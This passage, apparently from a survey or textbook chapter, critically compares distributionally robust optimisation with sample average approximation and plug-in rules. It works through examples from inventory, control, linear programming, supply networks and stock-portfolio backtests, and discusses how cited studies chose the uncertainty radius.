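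Gotoh and colleagues drew 5,000 datasets of 30 days each and calculated the average out-of-sample reward for a range of settings. SAA earned 189, and no cautious setting did better. The best optimistic setting earned 193. These figures must be slightly too high, since with the stated costs and demand even an order of 250 averages only about 191. Simulation error is the likely cause, and it should affect the differences between settings less than the rewards themselves. The theorem also doesn't cover this example, because it assumes a smooth payoff and the retailer's profit has a kink where her order equals demand.

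Even so, optimism helps her because of the shape of the demand distribution. Low-demand days are rare and their demand varies widely, so a sample with a few more of them than usual pulls SAA's order far below 250. Demand values just above 250 are close together, so an order that aims a little higher varies much less from sample to sample. Caution would push the order further down into the range where it varies most.

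The retailer would have to discover this from her own data. That is hardest with few observations, which is also when the right adjustment would help most. Gotoh and colleagues tested this with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed data to estimate how well each setting performs. With 30 observations, it picked the correct sign for $\delta$ in 88% of 500 datasets. With 15, it did so in 49%, no better than chance, and the average estimate was on the cautious side and about nine times as far from zero as the best value.

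### Caution as cheap insurance

For these reasons, Gotoh and colleagues do not recommend DRO as a way to raise the average. They complain that people call an application of DRO a success when its out-of-sample average exceeds SAA's. They defend DRO because a small amount of caution reduces the payoff's sensitivity to errors in the estimated distribution in proportion to $\delta$, while the estimated payoff falls only in proportion to $\delta^2$, so little estimated payoff is lost. Optimism always raises the sensitivity. In the inventory example, the extra reward from optimism came with a large increase in the payoff's variance.

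In smooth divergence problems, this sensitivity is proportional to the variance of the payoff, and Lam doubts that the variance deserves so much weight. Good and bad outcomes average out if the decision-maker uses the same decision many times, and if she dislikes risk, she should build that into the payoff from the start.

This is a fair reply to someone who wants lower variance as protection against bad luck, but it is less convincing to someone who fears that her probabilities are wrong. Wrong probabilities do the same damage every day, so it does not average out. If estimation noise made them wrong, however, the average regret already includes that damage. The protection is therefore most valuable against errors that more data of the same kind would not fix.

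### Which estimate to plug in

Both theorems take SAA as the starting point, and SAA uses nothing except the observed days. A decision-maker who knows something about the shape of the distribution has other plug-in rules to choose from. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compare SAA with two of them:

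- Estimate-then-optimise fits a family of distributions to the data by maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method, and then finds the best decision for the fitted distribution.
- Integrated estimation uses the same family but picks the parameters whose recommended decision would have earned the most on the observed data.

Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that, if the model family contains the true distribution and data are plentiful, estimate-then-optimise does at least as well as integrated estimation, which many researchers favour because it fits the model with the decision in mind. Under the same conditions, integrated estimation does at least as well as SAA. This ordering is stronger than the one in Lam's theorem because, for any level of regret, estimate-then-optimise has the lowest, or equal lowest, chance of exceeding it.

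This is because, when the model is correct, no nearly unbiased method can estimate the parameters with a smaller variance than maximum likelihood in large samples (the Cramér–Rao bound). Near the best decision, regret depends on the squared error in the parameters, so more precise estimates lower regret.

Suppose the baker's daily demand follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 loaves. A loaf still costs her 1 dollar and sells for 3, so she should order the amount that demand exceeds on a third of days, which is $30\ln 3$, or about 33. If she knows demand is exponential, she can estimate its mean from $n$ days and multiply by $\ln 3$. The variance of her order is then $(\ln 3)^2\times 900/n$, or about $1{,}086/n$. Under SAA, she orders the amount that demand exceeded on a third of the recorded days, which has a variance of about $1{,}800/n$. SAA's average regret is therefore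 about 66% higher, and this ratio does not shrink as she collects more data.

The comparison changes if demand is actually spread evenly between 0 and 60 loaves. The mean is still 30, so the exponential model still recommends about 33 loaves, but the best order is now 40. The table gives the average regret in dollars a day with 100 days of data.

| True demand | Exponential model | SAA |
|---|---|---|
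| Exponential, mean 30 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Even between 0 and 60 | 1.33 | 0.20 |

With the wrong model, 1.24 of the 1.33 dollars would remain even with unlimited data. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the ordering of all three rules reverses when the model family does not contain the true distribution. As the data grow, SAA's regret goes to zero, while the regret of estimate-then-optimise and integrated estimation can level off above zero, at a level at least as high for estimate-then-optimise as for integrated estimation.

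Integrated estimation would not help the baker in either case. Every order is optimal under the exponential model for some mean, so fitting the model to past profits gives the same order as SAA. Integrated estimation differs from SAA only when the model restricts the possible decisions, for example when one parameter determines the orders for several kinds of bread.

A correct model of demand reduces the baker's regret by a fixed proportion, which caution that shrinks to zero cannot do. This doesn't contradict Lam's theorem, because the model adds information that was not in her data. Knowing the shape of demand helps her more than any choice of radius, but she loses more from a wrong model than she would have gained from a correct one.

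### Forecasts that need no safety margin

Many decisions depend on a forecast that changes from case to case. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) ask when a cautious person can act on such forecasts as if they were true.

Forecasts are fully calibrated if, among all the cases with a given forecast, the average outcome equals that forecast. Someone who sees only the forecasts can then do no better on average than to treat them as correct. But full calibration becomes impractical when a forecast consists of many numbers, because the amount of data required grows exponentially with their number.

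For weaker guarantees, Kiyani and colleagues derive a robust policy whose uncertainty set contains every relationship between forecasts and average outcomes that the guarantee allows. If the forecasts are guaranteed to be right only on average over all cases, the policy ignores them and always takes the action that is best for the overall average outcome. If they are guaranteed to be right on average within each of several bands, the policy takes the action that is best for the average outcome in that band.

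Decision calibration is a guarantee tailored to the choice in question. It requires the forecasts to be right on average among the cases in which they would lead the decision-maker to take a given action, and it requires this for every action. The main theorem says that under decision calibration the plug-in policy is itself the robust policy. Two steps are enough to see why, if the payoff is a linear function of the outcome:

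1. Take all the cases in which the plug-in policy chooses a particular action. Its average payoff there depends only on the average outcome, which equals the average forecast. The policy therefore earns exactly what the forecasts promised, whichever relationship in the set is the true one.
2. One relationship in the set is that every forecast is exactly right. In that case, no policy can earn more than the plug-in policy, so no policy can have a better worst case.

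Suppose someone carries an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50%. On the days she carries it, the forecast is 60% half the time and 80% the other half, and it rains on 70% of those days. The forecasts for those days also average 70%, so they are calibrated for her purposes. Rain may fall on 45% of the "60%" days and 95% of the "80%" days, in which case she would do better to leave the umbrella at home when the forecast is 60%. But the true figures could also be 75% and 65%, and she can't tell which from the calibration guarantee. Carrying the umbrella on all of those days protects her equally well in both cases.

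Decision calibration also rules out the optimizer's curse for each action, because it requires the forecasts to be right on average after the choice as well as before it. Unbiased estimates of each option do not meet this condition, so the plug-in rule went wrong in the earlier examples. But the theorem assumes that the condition holds exactly, and a decision-maker has to check it with noisy data.

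Kiyani and colleagues ran experiments with forecasts that had a weaker guarantee than this. They trained one small neural network to predict daily bicycle rentals and another to predict Californian house prices. Training a network of this kind to minimise squared error makes its errors approximately uncorrelated with its forecasts, and they built the robust policy from that property alone. The policies chose one of three staffing levels for the bicycles and one of three investment levels for the houses. The table gives average payoffs on test data.

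| Test outcomes | Bicycles, plug-in | Bicycles, robust | Houses, plug-in | Houses, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Altered to hurt the robust policy | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Altered to hurt the plug-in policy | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

On the unaltered data (first row), the robust policy earned 2% less than the plug-in policy for bicycles and 4% less for houses. It earned more only when the researchers changed the outcomes to the worst ones the guarantee allowed, and in the bottom row it earned 5% more for bicycles and 7% more for houses. Those outcomes are artificial, so the experiments cannot show how often they would occur in practice. In both datasets, the plug-in policy was therefore better for someone who wants the highest average payoff and expects conditions to stay the same.

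### The price of too large a radius

How much harm an oversized radius does depends on the problem. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (Martin and Belgioioso, 2026) derives an upper limit on that harm for a standard engineering problem, in which an engineer has to keep a system, such as a small power grid, close to a target while random disturbances push it away. The system's next state is a linear function of its present state, her control input and the disturbance. Her loss is quadratic in the deviations from the target and in the control effort. She designs the controller once, from $N$ recorded disturbances, and protects it with a Wasserstein set of radius $\rho$.

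Let $\beta$ be the largest standard deviation of the recorded disturbances in any direction, and $\sigma$ the smallest true one. If the radius is large enough for the set to contain the true distribution with high probability, then with at least that probability

$$\text{cost of the robust controller} \;\le\; \text{lowest possible cost}\times\left[1+\frac{2\rho(2\beta+\rho)}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

For a small radius, the $\rho$ inside the bracket $(2\beta+\rho)$ hardly matters, so the limit on the excess cost grows roughly in proportion to the radius, but for a large radius it grows roughly with the square of the radius. If $\beta$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, the excess is at most 4% of the lowest possible cost at a radius of 0.01 and 42% at 0.1. The limit rises to six times the lowest possible cost at a radius of 1 and sixteen times at 2. The true excess may be much smaller than these limits.

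Guaranteeing a small excess takes a very large amount of data. To keep the excess below 10% in this example, the engineer needs a set with a radius of about 0.025 that still contains the true distribution. Halving the radius also halves the permitted excess, but it takes about $2^d$ times as much data, as with other Wasserstein sets of this kind. Here $d$ is the number of disturbance values over the whole period.

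In simulations, Martin and Belgioioso used far fewer samples than the guarantee requires, and the bound still held. They designed controllers for an unstable system over five time steps, with radii from 0.0001 to 2 and between 50 and 50,000 samples, and repeated the experiment ten times. With 50 or 100 samples, a small radius lowered the true cost. With more samples, every increase in the radius raised it. At the largest radii, the number of samples made almost no difference to the true cost.

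## Simulations in which the true answer is known

To compare rules by simulation, a researcher chooses a true distribution, draws many samples from it, applies each rule to each sample, and calculates what each decision would earn under the true distribution. Regret is then exact, apart from random error due to the finite number of repetitions. Simulations can also cover small samples, which Lam's theorem does not cover and where caution is most likely to raise average earnings.

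The weakness of these simulations is that their results depend on the conditions the researcher chooses. The robust rule halved the commuter's average regret when the train was truly better, but raised it by more than half when the bus was. Someone who had simulated only one of those cases would have reported that one rule was clearly better.

### Plans that break their limits

Noise can make a plan impossible to carry out, which is often worse than a lower payoff. In a linear program, the payoff and the limits on the plan, such as machine hours or storage space, are all linear, and the best plan usually uses some of the limits in full. If the planner's error in such a limit is equally likely to go in either direction, her plan breaks that limit half the time. With ten such limits and independent errors, her plan stays within all of them about once in a thousand attempts.

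A tiny error can also cause a large violation. Suppose an estimated 10,000 litres flow into a tank each day, 9,990 flow out, and the tank has room for the remaining 10. If the true inflow is 0.1% higher than the estimate, 20 litres are left over, twice what the tank has room for.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, looked for this problem in 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection for testing optimisation software. They solved each program as given and then slightly changed the coefficients that looked like measurements or estimates. In 13 of the 90, random changes of 0.01% pushed the plan more than 50% past at least one limit. They then solved robust versions of the programs and found that these plans "nearly lose nothing in optimality". A large linear program often has many plans that are almost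 equally good, and an optimiser that treats its data as exact does not favour those with some slack.

The extra computation is often manageable too. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust optimization* (2002) surveys linear programs and two wider classes of problem, and gives robust versions, or good approximations to them, that a computer can solve efficiently.

*The Price of Robustness*, a 2004 paper by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, measures the estimated payoff lost by guarding against errors in the inputs. One experiment involves choosing from 200 items to pack in a container with a weight limit of 4,000 units. Each item has an estimated weight of 20 to 29 units, and its true weight can differ from the estimate by up to 10%. Guarding against every item being as heavy as possible, as Soyster proposed in 1973, lowers the value of the load by 5.5%. Guarding against only about 37 items being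 at their heaviest lowers it by 1.5%, with at most a 0.6% chance of overloading.

The smaller margin is enough because independent errors partly cancel. If each item's weight is wrong by at most $d$, the standard deviation of the total error is at most $\sqrt{200}\,d$, or about $14d$. A margin of $37d$ is therefore more than 2.5 standard deviations. If the errors came from one faulty scale, they would not cancel, and the packer would need the full margin.

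Whether the robust plan earns her more on average depends on what an overloaded container costs her. The plug-in load is too heavy about half the time. If overloading costs a fraction $L$ of the load's value, the plug-in plan loses about $0.5L$ on average, and the robust plan loses at most $0.015+0.006L$. The robust plan is therefore better whenever $L$ is above about 3%. Delage's drug company had the same asymmetry between bad and good errors. Robust rules are thus especially likely to raise the average payoff when noise affects the limits. A planner who included the cost of overloading in her payoff and averaged over the possible errors would also leave a margin.

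### Ten observations of demand

The comparison is closer when noise affects only payoffs. Papavassilopoulos, Hanasusanto and Wang (2025), in *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to Quick Response Models under Demand Uncertainty*, simulate a manufacturer, such as a clothing firm, that buys material and makes some garments before it knows demand. After learning demand, it can turn leftover material into more garments. A garment sells for 0.60, its material costs 0.15, and making it costs 0.10 in advance or 0.20 afterwards.

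They drew demand from a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, and ran 50 trials at each sample size with three rules:

- SAA;
- a moment-based robust rule, whose uncertainty set contains every distribution with the same mean as the sample and the same average distance from the mean;
- Wasserstein DRO based on squared distances, with a radius of $0.1/\sqrt n$.

The moment-based rule earned the most with small samples, but SAA and Wasserstein DRO overtook it as the samples grew. Wasserstein DRO stayed ahead of SAA throughout. Papavassilopoulos and colleagues explain that a few observations give a better estimate of an average than of a whole distribution, but that the moment-based set never shrinks to the true distribution, however much data the firm has.

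The costs and the demand distribution also suited the moment-based rule. Its worst case puts all the probability on the lowest, average and highest demand, so the firm's purchases and production always match one of those three levels. With these costs and this kind of demand, the firm plans for average demand. If average demand is 100 garments, the best plan under the true distribution is to buy material for 103 and make 87 in advance. A firm that planned for 100 would earn within 0.7% of the highest possible profit. With different costs, the same rule might give a plan far from the best one.

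The comparison by Papavassilopoulos and colleagues is evidence that Wasserstein DRO with a small radius helps in this problem. They conclude that Wasserstein DRO is strictly superior to SAA, but they used only one demand distribution and one set of costs, and 50 trials are few for separating two rules that often make similar decisions.

The robust rules' largest gains come from a different comparison, with a policy that used no demand data and was designed for demand spread evenly between zero and a maximum. When demand followed a skewed beta distribution, both robust rules, using ten observations of demand, earned about 141% more than that policy. A firm that knew the true distribution would have earned about 148% more. By a rough calculation, SAA would have earned about 130% more, so most of the 141% gain comes from using the data.

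### Corrupted forecasts in a network

In *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026) study a planner who must send 10 units through a network of 10 junctions and 30 links as cheaply as possible. She first predicts the cost of each link from five covariates, which are observable facts such as the weather. The standard method, smart predict-then-optimise, fits the prediction model so that the resulting decisions have low regret, much like the integrated estimation that Elmachtoub and colleagues studied. The robust method also penalises each plan in proportion to the overall size of its flows.

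Both methods were fitted to 100 clean observations and then tested on 100 datasets with corrupted covariates. Regret averaged 10.3 for the robust method, with a standard deviation of 2.9 across the datasets, and 32.5 for the standard method, with a standard deviation of 6.7. In a network twice the size, the averages were 7.8 for the robust method and 28.6 for the standard one. Doubling the size of the uncertainty set in the original network narrowed the gap, but the robust method still had lower regret on all 100 datasets.

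The penalty works like the one that an ellipsoidal uncertainty set imposes on a portfolio. Splitting a shipment across several routes reduces the penalty and limits the damage from a wrong forecast for any one link. Under the standard method, the planner fills whichever routes look cheapest, and a small change in the forecasts can move the whole shipment to different routes.

A third method applies caution in another part of the calculation. The planner raises the predicted cost of each link to its worst value and then optimises as usual. Average regret on most of the corrupted datasets was between 38 and 85, well above the standard method's 32.5. The increase is a fixed amount per unit on each link, so the planner gains nothing by spreading the shipment and, using the changed forecasts, may send all of it down a bad route.

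These tests provide little evidence about ordinary estimation noise. The error in each covariate ranged from minus one to plus five times the true value, so on average the planner saw three times the real figure. Caunhye and colleagues also kept the corruption within the range that the robust method guards against. Their formula for generating the data sets each link's expected cost from the average covariates, regardless of that observation's own covariates, so the covariates contain no useful information about a particular day's costs. The corruption would not have affected a planner who ignored them and used each link's average past cost. The experiment supports the robust method for someone who has to rely on badly biased readings and has a rough idea of how wrong they can be.

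### When the uncertain option is the better one

Robust optimisation did worse than the plug-in rule in an example from the 2015 Winter Simulation Conference. Hong and Lam (2015), in *A Statistical Perspective on Linear Programs with Uncertain Parameters*, consider the problem

$$\text{maximise } \theta x_1 + x_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_1\le 1,\;\; x_1+x_2\le 2,\;\; x_1,x_2\ge 0.$$

A farmer has two acres. Her usual crop earns 1 per acre for certain. A new crop will grow on only one of the acres, where it would earn an unknown amount $\theta$, so she should plant it there if $\theta$ is above 1. The true value of $\theta$ is 2. She has 20 trial results with a standard deviation of 5, so the standard error of their average is $5/\sqrt{20}$, or about 1.12.

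Under the plug-in rule, she rejects the new crop if the trials average less than 1, which happens 19% of the time. Hong and Lam's robust rule subtracts 1.645 standard errors, or 1.84, so she rejects the crop unless the trials average at least 2.84. That threshold is higher than the crop's true value, and she makes the wrong choice 77% of the time. Each wrong choice gives a regret of 1. In 100 simulated repetitions, Hong and Lam found this regret in about 20% of cases for the plug-in rule and 80% for the robust rule. With this true value, the robust rule can't do better than the plug-in rule on any sample, because it only adds cases in which she rejects the better crop.

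Hong and Lam call a true value of 2 an "unlucky scenario" for robust optimisation and note that the robust rule would have done better if the true value had been 1/2. The formulas for the normal distribution give the average regret in both cases.

| Standard errors subtracted | New crop earns 2 | New crop earns 0.5 | Both equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plug-in) | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
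| 1.645 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

Caution often helped the decision-maker who had noisy estimates of ten options, because it ruled out worthless options that looked good by luck. The farmer has only one uncertain crop, so caution helps only if new crops tend to be worse than the usual one.

Hong and Lam worry that both rules are all-or-nothing, because the farmer gets the decision either exactly right or as wrong as it can be. They test bagging (bootstrap aggregation) as one alternative. The farmer draws 20 results at random from her 20 trials, allowing repeats, finds the best plan for that new sample, and repeats this many times. She then plants the average of the plans, which usually puts the new crop on part of an acre. With bagging, the share of runs with a regret close to 1 fell to about 2%. Choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case regret over the interval reduced that share to about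 1%.

However, bagging does not raise her average payoff. If the resampled averages are approximately normal and the new crop earns 2, her average regret is 0.26 with bagging and 0.19 with the plug-in rule. Bagging lowers her average squared regret from 0.19 to 0.13. It is therefore better for someone who minds one large mistake more than several small ones, but worse for someone who just wants the highest average payoff.

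### Choosing the radius

The set's radius affects all these results, and researchers usually choose it in one of two ways. One is to pick a confidence level, such as 95%, and make the set large enough to contain the true distribution that often. The other is to try several radii on resampled or held-out data and keep the one with the highest average payoff. In their calibration study, Gotoh and colleagues find that the first method is often too cautious and the second is often not cautious enough.

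They recommend a bootstrap calculation that estimates the mean and the variance of the payoff at each radius:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the observed data, allowing repeats.
2. Find the robust decision for that sample at each radius on a list.
3. Calculate the mean and variance of the payoff that each decision would earn on the original data.
4. Repeat many times and combine the results for each radius, including the variation in mean payoff from one resample to another.

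In this simulation, the observed data serve as the true distribution. The decision-maker can plot mean against variance and stop increasing the radius when reducing the variance further would worsen the mean too much.

Gotoh and colleagues first checked the method on an inventory problem with simulated demand, using samples of 10, 30 and 50. The results agreed with their theory, and the bootstrap curve matched the shape of the true curve more closely as the sample grew.

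They then applied it to 50 months of real monthly returns on ten American industry portfolios. Based on the bootstrap curve, a good $\delta$, their setting for the amount of caution, was between 2 and 5. Confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 99% gave values of 30, 31 and 33, and even a level of 20% gave 23. In three later periods of 50 months, the portfolios based on the usual confidence levels had low variance but a substantially lower average payoff.

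All the confidence levels give large values because the set has to allow for errors in all 50 weights at once. In the reweighted set that Duchi and Namkoong used, a penalty of $k$ standard errors allows for all weights whose squared deviations, $(np_i-1)^2$, add up to at most $k^2$. When 50 months are drawn from 50 with repeats, some months get no weight and others get two or three times their share. The squared deviations then add up to 49 on average, so a typical resample lies about 7 standard errors out. A 95% lower bound for the average payoff of one decision needs only about 1.6 standard errors. Gotoh and colleagues used a different divergence, but most of their set's size also covers errors that hardly affect the payoff of any particular portfolio.

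Choosing $\delta$ by average payoff alone gave zero in the portfolio example. Gotoh and colleagues object that this gives up a reduction in variance that would lower average payoff only slightly. But for an investor who cares only about average payoff, zero is the best estimate of the right setting, and calling it insufficiently robust assumes the investor has a different goal.

A small radius can also make decisions less stable. In another of their examples, a decision-maker with ten observations spends an amount $x$ to reduce a loss of uncertain size, and the best amount is 1. With a $\delta$ of only 0.04, her average spending rises by 0.75 and its variance rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The robust rule adds an amount that depends on the estimated variability of the losses, which is imprecise with only ten observations. By a rough calculation, her average regret rises from about 0.05 to 0.33.

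### Radii chosen with hindsight

Some experiments choose the radius using the true distribution, which no decision-maker would know. In *Scenario-based Regularization*, Fonseca and Junca (2025) test their method on a retailer who orders five products before knowing demand. The method is SAA plus a penalty for how strongly the retailer's cost responds to small changes in demand. To save computation, it measures this response at 5 or 15 representative days instead of every observed day. A setting $\varepsilon$ controls the weight of the penalty, and $\varepsilon = 0$ gives SAA.

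They had good reason to look for an alternative to Wasserstein DRO. They prove that the version based on plain distances always gives the same orders as SAA in this problem, as it did for the baker. The version based on squared distances is generally too hard to solve exactly for large problems of this type.

They drew 200 samples of 50 days each. For each sample, they calculated the orders for a range of values of $\varepsilon$, evaluated them on 100,000 new days from the true distribution, and kept the $\varepsilon$ with the lowest average cost on those days. In the vast majority of samples, the new method had a lower average cost than SAA and a smaller gap between that average and its cost on the worst 5% of days. Using 15 representative days worked better than using 5.

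Comparing SAA with the best setting for each sample favours the adjustable method whether or not caution is useful. The settings range down towards zero, where the method becomes SAA, so the best one can hardly do worse than SAA and will often do better by luck.

The single-asset example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the investor has a hundred years of data, and a researcher who knows the true mean can cut her plug-in stake by a different proportion in each sample. The researcher cuts the stake to exactly the right size when her estimate is too high, which happens about half the time, and leaves it alone when the estimate is too low. This halves her average regret, from 0.5% a year to 0.25%. Investing the best fixed fraction of the plug-in stake in every sample would reduce it by only 0.07 percentage points.

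The same procedure would make raising the stake look just as good. If the researcher could only raise it, average regret would again fall by about half, because she would correct every estimate that was too low. Hindsight tuning therefore cannot distinguish useful adjustments from useless ones.

Caution may still have helped Fonseca and Junca's retailer. A missed sale costs the retailer more than an unsold unit, so the penalty encourages larger orders. Demand has a long upper tail, and ordering somewhat too little costs more than ordering too much by the same amount. Larger orders could therefore reduce the average cost even if $\varepsilon$ were fixed in advance. But the 200 comparisons combine any such gain with the benefit of choosing $\varepsilon$ afterwards, so the size of the real improvement is unknown.

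Choosing one setting for all samples is a milder form of hindsight. Gotoh and colleagues did this in the inventory example where optimism beat SAA, but they averaged over so many datasets that luck in individual samples barely affected the choice. In their comparison with SAA, Papavassilopoulos and colleagues used the same formula for the radius at every sample size, which also rules out tuning to each sample. The constant 0.1 was still a choice, however.

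A fair test of a complete method uses only the training data to choose the radius and make the decision, and uses the true distribution only to calculate the final payoff. Mistakes in choosing the radius then reduce the robust rule's payoff, as they would in practice.

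## Records from stock portfolios, auctions and online experiments

Researchers can't calculate regret in real markets, but they can compare what different rules would have earned. In a backtest, they go through past records month by month, apply each rule to only the data available at the time, and record the return over the following month. Stock portfolios provide the longest run of such tests because share price records go back many decades.

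### How an optimiser magnifies small errors

Most of these tests concern mean-variance optimisation, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. The investor maximises her portfolio's average return minus a penalty for its variance. The investor with one risky asset had the same payoff, but an investor with many assets has to estimate an average return and a variance for each asset and a correlation for each pair. That makes 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50.

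In 1989 Richard Michaud called plug-in portfolio optimisers "estimation-error maximizers". They put the most money into assets with high estimated returns and low estimated risks, and those are the assets whose estimates are most likely to be too favourable. Correlated assets make the problem worse.

Suppose two share funds both earn 5% a year more than the safe rate, with a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.95. An investor who knew this would put 64% of her wealth into each and get a payoff of 3.2% a year. Suppose instead that she knows the risks but has estimated the returns from ten years of data, and gets 6% for one fund and 4% for the other. The 2-point gap is only one standard error, but because the funds move almost together, buying the first and selling the second short (borrowing shares to sell, to profit if they fall) looks like a nearly riskless way to earn the difference.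 Under the plug-in rule she puts 564% of her wealth into the first fund and sells short 436% in the second, for a payoff of −1.8% a year. If her broker had forbidden short selling, she would have put 150% into the first fund and nothing into the second, for a payoff of 3.0%.

### Fourteen models against equal weights

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 optimisation models with equal weighting, which ignores the data and puts the same amount into every asset. They used seven sets of real returns and three measures. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation. The certainty-equivalent return is the average return minus a penalty for variance, which is what the investor is trying to maximise. Turnover is the amount of trading. None of the models was consistently better than equal weighting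 on any of the three measures.

They also calculated that, with parameters typical of the American stock market, the optimising investor would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to overtake equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Both figures come to 120 months per asset, as expected if estimating each extra asset's mean return adds the same loss and that loss is inversely proportional to the length of the record.

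Several of the beaten models were designed to correct for estimation error. Some shrank the estimated returns towards a common value, some ignored the estimated returns and minimised variance, and some banned short selling. Another was the mixture of portfolios that Kan and Zhou proposed to reduce losses from noise. A correction for noise can therefore be sound in theory and still do no better than a rule that uses no estimates.

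Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison on six of the datasets with returns up to 2023. Each month they fitted the models to the previous 120 months and charged 0.5% for every trade. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios. The "same data" column gives the plug-in portfolio's ratio on the returns the investor used to choose it.

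| Dataset (number of assets) | Equal weights | Plug-in, same data | Plug-in, new data | Shrunken returns | Plug-in, no short selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 sectors (11) | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| US industries (11) | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Country indexes (9) | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| US market factors (3) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| US size and value groups (21) | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
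| Size and value groups with factors (24) | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.22 |

No model beat equal weights on all six datasets. More models beat equal weights on at least one dataset than in the original study. Gelmini and Uberti attribute this to the more volatile markets of the past twenty years. Longer estimation windows and yearly instead of monthly trading did not change the overall result.

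The table's comparison of shrinkage with the plain plug-in rule bears more directly on noise. Shrinkage has a higher Sharpe ratio on every dataset, though usually by a small margin. The results for certainty-equivalent returns are mixed. The plug-in portfolio of industries had a certainty equivalent of −142% a month, against 0.8% for equal weights, because it held enormous offsetting positions. Shrinkage raised this to −95%. It also cut the losses on the country indexes and market factors, but slightly lowered the payoff on the other three datasets. This is evidence that shrinkage led to better decisions than the plug-in rule, at least where the plug-in rule did very badly, although equal weights avoided those losses altogether.

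### A market where optimising paid

*Optimal and naive diversification in an emerging market* reports the reverse result from tests of 13 rules on five sets of Chinese share returns from 1996 to 2016. Mean-variance optimisation without short selling beat equal weights, most clearly when there were many assets. Rules that only minimised variance did not beat equal weights. When short selling was allowed, trading costs wiped out almost all of the optimiser's profit.

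The paper's explanation is that Chinese shares were more often mispriced. If average returns differ a lot, an investor gains more by estimating them, which can outweigh the loss from noise. DeMiguel and colleagues had found that equal weights do better when there are many assets. The two findings are compatible, because each additional asset brings another noisy estimate and another chance to find a mispriced share. Which effect is larger depends on the market. The Chinese study did not test robust rules with explicit uncertainty sets, so it supports estimating returns under a firm limit on positions but is not evidence for or against worst-case optimisation.

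### Equal weights as extreme caution

Equal weighting is a robust choice with an unlimited radius, even though it appears to involve no optimisation. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) cites a 2012 proof by Georg Pflug and colleagues that the distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) portfolio approaches equal weights as the uncertainty set grows without bound.

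A simple version of the argument uses the Wasserstein penalty, which is the radius $r$ times the overall size of the holdings. Write $w_i$ for the share of wealth in asset $i$. The investor maximises

$$\text{estimated payoff} - r\sqrt{w_1^2+\dots+w_N^2}, \qquad w_1+\dots+w_N=1.$$

As $r$ grows, the estimated payoff stops mattering and she simply minimises the square root, which means holding equal amounts of every asset. The success of equal weights therefore supports strong caution when estimates are very poor, but it doesn't show that the best radius is infinite. Whether extreme caution leads to equal weights also depends on the shape of the set. If the penalty is proportional to the portfolio's risk, as it is for an ellipsoid fitted to the standard errors and correlations, extreme caution leads to the portfolio with the lowest variance instead.

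### Robust portfolios with moderate radii

Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Portfolio Selection by Joint Estimation-Robustness Optimization with the Return and Risk Constraints*, ran a backtest in which the radius accounted for nearly all the difference in results. They took weekly returns on the shares in six indexes from 2019 to 2023, fitted each rule to the previous 156 weeks, and tested it on the last 104. None of the rules allowed short selling. The table gives average returns in percent a year.

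| Index | Plug-in | Robust, 95% set | Robust, much smaller set | Largest set that meets a return target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAX | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Hang Seng | 26.4 | 0.1 | 20.3 | 19.3 |
| NASDAQ-100 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 19.3 |
| S&P 500 | 24.9 | 1.2 | 22.8 | 41.3 |
| Russell 1000 | 23.5 | 2.2 | 23.4 | 29.8 |
| Russell 2000 | 9.9 | 3.2 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

When the uncertainty set was sized to contain the true average returns with 95% confidence, the robust rule earned less than the plug-in rule on five of the six indexes. Its published return for the Russell 2000 looks too high, since the Sharpe ratio beside it implies about 1.3%. An ellipsoid that covers the average returns of 485 shares at once has to extend about 23 standard errors from the estimate. The penalty is then so large that the estimated returns have little effect on the portfolio, and the robust portfolios performed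 almost exactly like minimum-variance portfolios. With a much smaller radius, the robust rule's returns were close to the plug-in rule's, but slightly lower on five indexes.

The last column shows the method that Wang and colleagues build on, which beat the plug-in rule on five indexes. The investor states a required return and picks the portfolio that achieves it over the largest possible uncertainty set, much as in Ben-Haim's info-gap theory. Here this means maximising the ratio of the estimated return above the target to the estimated risk. The rule uses the estimates uncorrected and selects a different balance of return and risk, with somewhat more risk on average, so its higher returns are weak evidence that correcting for noise helped. The published standard deviations, about 3% for the minimum-variance portfolios, also look far too low for a year's risk on shares, so the ranking of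 the rules is more trustworthy than the size of the differences.

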